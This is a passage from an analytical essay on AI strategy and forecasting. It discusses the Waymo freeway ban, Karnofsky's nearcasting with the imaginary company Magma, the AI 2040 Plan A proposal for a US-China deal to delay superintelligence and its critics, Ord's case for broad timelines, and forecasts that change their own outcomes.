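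The most specific result, and the least certain, is a reported agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed to this, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The leaders also left open what the guardrails would forbid and how either country could check that the other was complying. The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

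### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo's driverless cars show how rules can limit a technology with a good safety record. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

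California had reasons to act despite that figure. An average over so many miles is weak evidence about how the cars behave at a closed section of freeway. A fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet on the same day, unlike one human driver's bad habit. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

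The ban was also limited to freeways. A week after it began, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Alexander puts the company's regulatory delay at only about five years, and expects AI that does well in lightly regulated jobs to win over regulators elsewhere. That may well happen, but the freeway ban shows that regulators can withdraw permission, so a forecast of adoption should allow for reversals as well as delays.

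### What has held so far

Total employment has held up, and so has base pay in the American data. Most companies have added AI to their existing ways of working without reorganising around it. Governments have passed laws and opened talks, but they have left AI developers largely free to decide what to build. However, hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI has weakened in at least two countries, programmers work quite differently from two years ago, and hardening a network is no longer enough to keep it safe from AI.

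Most of the changes are ones that a person or a single company could make alone. A manager can leave a junior post empty without anyone's consent, and a programmer can start using an agent in an afternoon. Dismissing staff, redesigning a company or agreeing a treaty involves many more people, some of whom will object. This is also why stable total employment can be misleading. The gap in young people's employment grew by about four percentage points in the past year. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 35% by mid-2030, although the labour market would not have looked very different from one year to the next.

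## How the assumed starting point changes strategic plans

Anyone who plans for powerful AI has to assume something about what the world will be like when it arrives. Planners who don't think about this usually assume today's companies, governments and technology. That assumption can be useful, but only if the planner makes it deliberately and remembers having made it.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method called nearcasting. Planners assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that could greatly speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's, and they answer strategic questions about it on that basis. The name comes from nowcasting, such as estimating who would win an election if people voted today.

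Karnofsky's difficulty was that the same action can help under one theory of the future and do harm under another. If the main danger is that people lose control of AI, a careful company should slow down. If the main danger is that a reckless rival gets there first, the company may need to hurry. It is hard to choose between these when the AI in question is some unknown number of decades away. Fixing the details makes the choice easier, so Karnofsky described an imaginary company called Magma:

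- Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year.
- It trains AI by trial and error, with people approving or disapproving of what the AI does, and it understands little of what happens inside the model.
- It can hold an AI back for 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a rival releasing a similar one first.
- AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not yet fully automated research or pushed economic growth above 30% a year.

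A planner can now ask which safety tests Magma could finish in those months, and what it should do with the AI afterwards.

Near-human AI is central to the stories that Karnofsky went on to build this way. Magma's first powerful AIs are "human-level-ish", so they can do useful research, but simple precautions could still work on them. Magma has them check one another's work and sets many copies to finding ways to make their more powerful successors safe. This strategy depends heavily on how long the near-human stage lasts. The copies can get a great deal done in two years, but they will hardly have started if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks.

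One early reader objected to the name "nearcast" because election and weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and so improve their methods, but nobody will ever find out what Magma should have done. The reader suggested a more accurate name, "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. Karnofsky had already conceded much of this, and expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He hoped to get a weaker kind of feedback by repeating the exercise every few years and seeing whether the recommended actions change. That would show whether the advice is stable, although stable advice can still be wrong.

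A more serious problem is that the world will have changed by the time transformative AI arrives. If life is still much as it is today when AI is a year from transforming everything, the change must be extremely sudden, and Karnofsky thought the real transition would probably be less sudden. Some details are also out of date. In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranged from about four to eight months, so a company that held back its best model for 24 months would probably lose its lead unless its rivals were equally cautious.

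None of this refutes the method, because assuming something is different from predicting it. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for particular contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. A nearcast is also most realistic in the cases where AI arrives soonest, when people will have had the least time to prepare. But a funder who rejects every ten-year project because AI is a year away in the nearcast is mistakenly treating it as a forecast.

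### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. Lawfare describes the technique as "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

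They assume that AI will keep improving at least as fast as it has. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, said "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By "status quo" Larsen means the present race between AI developers, whereas many of the plan's critics mean life going on much as it does now.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains it step by step in *Introducing Plan A*:

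1. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that events are out of its control. It fears that China would overtake it if it slowed down alone, so it proposes joint rules. China agrees, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace the existing chips through sales records, and the authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
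3. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the top human experts.
5. Vast numbers of these AIs work in guarded data centres on how to make superintelligence safe. Around 2040, once people have good reason to trust them, governments give AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

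The plan also lets each country destroy the other's newer AI chips. For example, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each country could reach the other's chips. Without this safeguard, if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before.

This is a slowdown only compared with the paper's forecast of what would happen otherwise. In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments later cap it at one doubling a year. They also have to stop one country from growing much faster than another. If American output grew by 150% a year and Chinese output by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. Only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by 2036 or 2037. Most people live on a "citizen's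 dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a huge fall in prices.

Plan A treats the length of the near-human stage as something governments can choose, while most forecasters treat it as something to estimate. Its proposed deal would keep AI in that stage until the mid-2030s, then hold it at expert level for several more years.

### Which steps depend on the baseline

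The story drops the unchanged-institutions baseline only for America. It assumes that America makes wise decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests in a believable way. Several steps also depend on assumptions that could be false.

| Step | Assumption behind it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a deal at all | Superintelligence will otherwise arrive in about 2030 | AI that levels off or improves slowly |
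| Persuading China | The United States stays clearly ahead | China catches up, or does not think its lag is dangerous |
| Controlling chips | Dangerous AI needs huge data centres | A training method that works on modest hardware |
| Finishing by about 2040 | Deals between rivals break down within a decade or two | Relations good enough for a much longer pause |
| Leaving AI to private companies | Governments are content to regulate them | A government that takes the companies over |

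The first row matters most. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Alexander writes that none of this really matters if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, but that seems to understate the harm. The deal would still have held back useful products and given two governments close control over computing, to prevent something that was not going to happen.

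How confident does a government need to be before it signs? Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, *B* the benefit of the deal if so, and *C* its cost if not. Signing is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A probability above 10% is enough if the gain is nine times the loss, but it has to be above 50% if the two are equal. Two people can therefore agree on every date and still disagree about the deal, because one thinks it would save civilisation and the other thinks it would probably fail. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out the plan. The authors give a 5–20% chance that anything like the plan will happen.

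The plan also has the economy growing much faster than most forecasts do. At 85% a year, output doubles in less than 14 months. At the roughly 4% that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected with rapid AI progress, it takes nearly 18 years. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would barely affect the recommendations. That is true of the chip inspections but less true of the politics, since the authors reject a complete shutdown partly because they think a deal will last longer if it keeps making people richer.

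### The dispute over whether the deal could work

China's motive for agreeing to a deal depends on the second row of the table. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. China's leaders may not believe that an eight-month lag threatens them, even if it does. Kokotajlo conceded in reply that the argument that China would agree would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise how dangerous a small gap could be. But the United States would have more reason to want a deal if it were losing its lead.

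In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both China and the United States. China would want access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The talks of autumn 2026 did not get far enough to test this. Mowshowitz replies that many treaties looked impossible until the countries had strong enough reasons to sign, and that there would be a lot to gain from this one. That is a fair reply for a crisis in which both governments are frightened of AI, but it helps little before then.

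The deal also lacks a way to settle disagreements. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. According to the critique, international agreements exist largely to avoid this, and neither country would let the other cripple its economy without first knowing how they would resolve a dispute. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better procedure. They still thought inspections without one would be better than the present situation. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign.

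Other critics think the plan controls the wrong thing. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover a far more efficient way to train AI, so limits on giant data centres would do little good. The team replied that the plan also slows down work on algorithms. In a reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. That gap is reassuring only if a breakthrough improves efficiency by much less than 30-fold.

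Another commenter doubted that officials could slow algorithmic progress at all, and imagined an Indian company whose new training data makes its AI slightly smarter. In this scenario, regulators elsewhere have 200 staff, many other complaints to handle and a president with no time. By the time anyone is sure that the change matters, three more companies have copied it. The commenter would prefer to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, since these are large physical objects and would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he saw a risk that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful if nobody else had any.

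The disagreement is about which baseline to assume for international relations. The commenter expects the world to become more peaceful and democratic during a long pause, as Europe has over the past century, so waiting helps humanity. The authors expect deals between rivals to break down over time. Alexander's examples are New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If the authors are right, a pause without a deadline mostly wastes time, but if the commenter is right, the deadline forces people to take a risk they could have avoided.

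The plan's critics and authors also compare it with different futures. The writer Ramez Naam calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian, and the critique warns that monitored data centres would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing Plan A with a future in which AI develops freely and nothing goes badly wrong. Kokotajlo compares the plan with a race in which a few companies or one government control the most powerful AI, where he thinks surveillance would be worse. Both comparisons can be correct, so the argument about freedom depends largely on what would happen without the plan.

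### Planning for early and late dates together

A planner who can't tell which future is coming may not have to choose one to plan for. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, and should plan for the whole range. Informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and most of them are very unsure themselves.

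Ord's main example was Kokotajlo, who in early 2026 thought 2028 was the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord restates this forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance during the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier, so his range is probably narrower now. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

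The date affects what kind of world a plan has to work in. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of today's leading companies and politicians will probably still be in place. By 2035 a financial crash may have removed some of the companies, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own during 13 years of American export controls. Unemployment may also have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people who take later dates seriously to be less attached to today's companies and politicians, to consider approaches that would fail now, and to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI takes longer than expected.

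Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within that time is about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its value, and remains the best option if, before this discount, it was more than 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 60% would need the book to be 2.5 times as good. This is a high bar, but Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

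Ord thinks the world at large prepares too little for an early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for a late one. The two groups should therefore change their plans in opposite directions, even if they agree on the probabilities.

### Dividing a budget between three projects

Suppose the near-human stage will last another 1, 5 or 20 years, and a funder can support three projects:

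- An emergency plan for today's AI companies and officials, ready in six months. It will be useful only if the stage lasts one year, because it will soon be out of date.
- A training programme for government AI inspectors, which takes four years to pay off. It will be useful if the stage lasts 5 or 20 years.
- A new field of research, which takes 15 years. It will be useful only if the stage lasts 20 years, but it will then be worth twice as much as either of the others.

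Suppose also that each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount of value. Each extra pound then adds less value the more a project already has, so the funder should usually support all three. The best split funds each project in proportion to its value multiplied by the chance it will be useful. If the three lengths have chances of 20%, 60% and 20%, the emergency plan scores 0.2, the training 0.8 (because it is useful in two cases) and the research 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. The total is 1.4, so the emergency plan should get 0.2/1.4, or 14%.

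| Chance of 1, 5 and 20 years | Emergency plan | Inspectors | Research field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 9% | 36% | 55% |

The shares change a lot between rows, but no project drops to zero, partly because of the assumption about doubling. If projects needed a minimum sum to work, the funder might do better to abandon the least promising one.

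The emergency plan can deserve a much larger share than this. If the stage ends within a year, hardly anyone else will have finished preparing, so a good plan might make a much larger difference than the same effort would in a longer stage. If it is worth four times as much, its score in the middle row, where it has only a 20% chance of being useful, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The best split then becomes 40% for the emergency plan, 40% for the inspectors and 20% for the research.

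This argument weakens as more people act on it. If other funders have already paid for five emergency plans, a sixth may add very little, and the forgotten research field may be the better choice. A funder therefore has to consider what others are supporting as well as the probabilities.

Timing also favours the short project. A 15-year project can start as late as year five and still finish within a 20-year stage, and the four-year training can start after one year and still just fit into a five-year stage. The emergency plan has to start immediately. A funder with a new budget every year could therefore spend more on the plan at first and then move to the others. If the near-human stage hasn't ended after a year, the chances in the middle row become 75% that it lasts five years and 25% that it lasts 20, and the best split becomes two-thirds for the inspectors and one-third for the research.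 In practice a year's delay would do some harm, because the real stage will not last exactly five years and good staff are hard to find at short notice.

### Decisions that nobody can divide

A funder who is unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon can support several kinds of work, but a country must choose whether to sign a treaty. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised this difficulty in response to Plan A. He would oppose the plan if AI were going to stay a normal technology and lean towards it if superintelligence were coming by 2030, but he has no idea which of these worlds we live in. Some work is useful in both, such as more secure software and better protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks such work would not be nearly enough if superintelligence came soon.

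Sarma and colleagues separate policies in a similar way. Some are worthwhile whatever the date, such as hiring government experts who can test AI systems and track their progress. Others depend on the timeline. Strict safety rules in the near future make sense only if near-human AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives later. A common argument for the strict rules is that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues reply that acting early has real downsides, which are hard to see because nobody can count the inventions that a bad regulation prevented. Taken to its extreme, the argument for strict rules could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

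They suggest acting on different evidence in different fields. Security agencies should respond when an AI first shows a dangerous ability in tests, before its developer releases it, and should assume that the earlier of the plausible dates is right. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages measurably change, but governments have to start setting up the programmes before then because that takes years. Funding for research and training should stay steady. By these rules, security agencies should act now on the network break-ins in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, while governments should respond to the unclear evidence on young people's jobs mainly by getting programmes ready.

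Buterin goes further, proposing that people who disagree about AI agree in advance on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25% or a terrible pandemic, and take a slowdown seriously if enough of them happen by a certain date. Each side should accept because it expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI has passed many supposed red lines without much reaction. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has also passed professional exams and difficult benchmarks without much reaction. They prefer signs that prompt planners to reconsider their assumptions rather than act automatically, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research.

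The choice of event that triggers a promised slowdown matters as much as the promise. If AI's abilities grow faster than its adoption, as Alexander expects, unemployment might not reach 25% until it is too late for a slowdown to help. The share of AI research that is automated would give an earlier warning, but only AI companies can measure it well, and they may not want to report a figure that would trigger the slowdown.

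### Forecasts that change what they predict

Governments and companies react to forecasts of AI. Sarma and colleagues' main example of such a reaction is from the chip industry, where Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target. Companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do so. Forecasts that AI will arrive soon can similarly attract money and talent, which brings AI sooner. They can also frighten governments into regulating it.

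A forecast that assumes no government action can therefore provoke the action that makes it false. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they intervene. Suppose also that the more alarming the published forecast is, the likelier they are to intervene, so that a forecast of 60% produces a 60% chance of intervention. The true chance of superintelligence by 2030 is then

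0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

The forecaster could try to correct this by publishing 30% instead. Governments would then have only a 30% chance of intervening, and the true chance would rise to 45%. The only forecast that remains correct after people have read it is the value of *p* for which

*p* = (1 − *p*) × 60% + *p* × 10%,

which is 40%. Real governments don't respond so neatly, and nobody knows how strongly they would react. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by publishing the two conditional figures, 60% and 10%, along with a separate estimate of whether governments will act. The conditional figures don't depend on how readers respond, and they also show a government how much difference it could make.

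Forecasting a danger can also bring it about. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of Plan A, thinks the plan makes a race between the United States and China more likely by treating one as the default. He expects both governments to become nervous about AI's effects at home, which could make each cautious without a treaty. Mowshowitz replies that people in Washington already talk about a race and would dismiss a plan that ignored this.

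Ngo also wanted the dates after the deal removed. Because 2040 is in the title, many people will conclude that even those most worried about AI want to hand over power by then, and a slower plan may come to seem extreme. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of story needs dates, and that critics would have mocked one without them.

A forecaster whose warning works may get no credit for it. Ord notes that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. If governments made a deal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, anyone who had publicly named 2030 would look wrong throughout the 2030s, and the public might stop listening during the years when public support for the deal mattered most.
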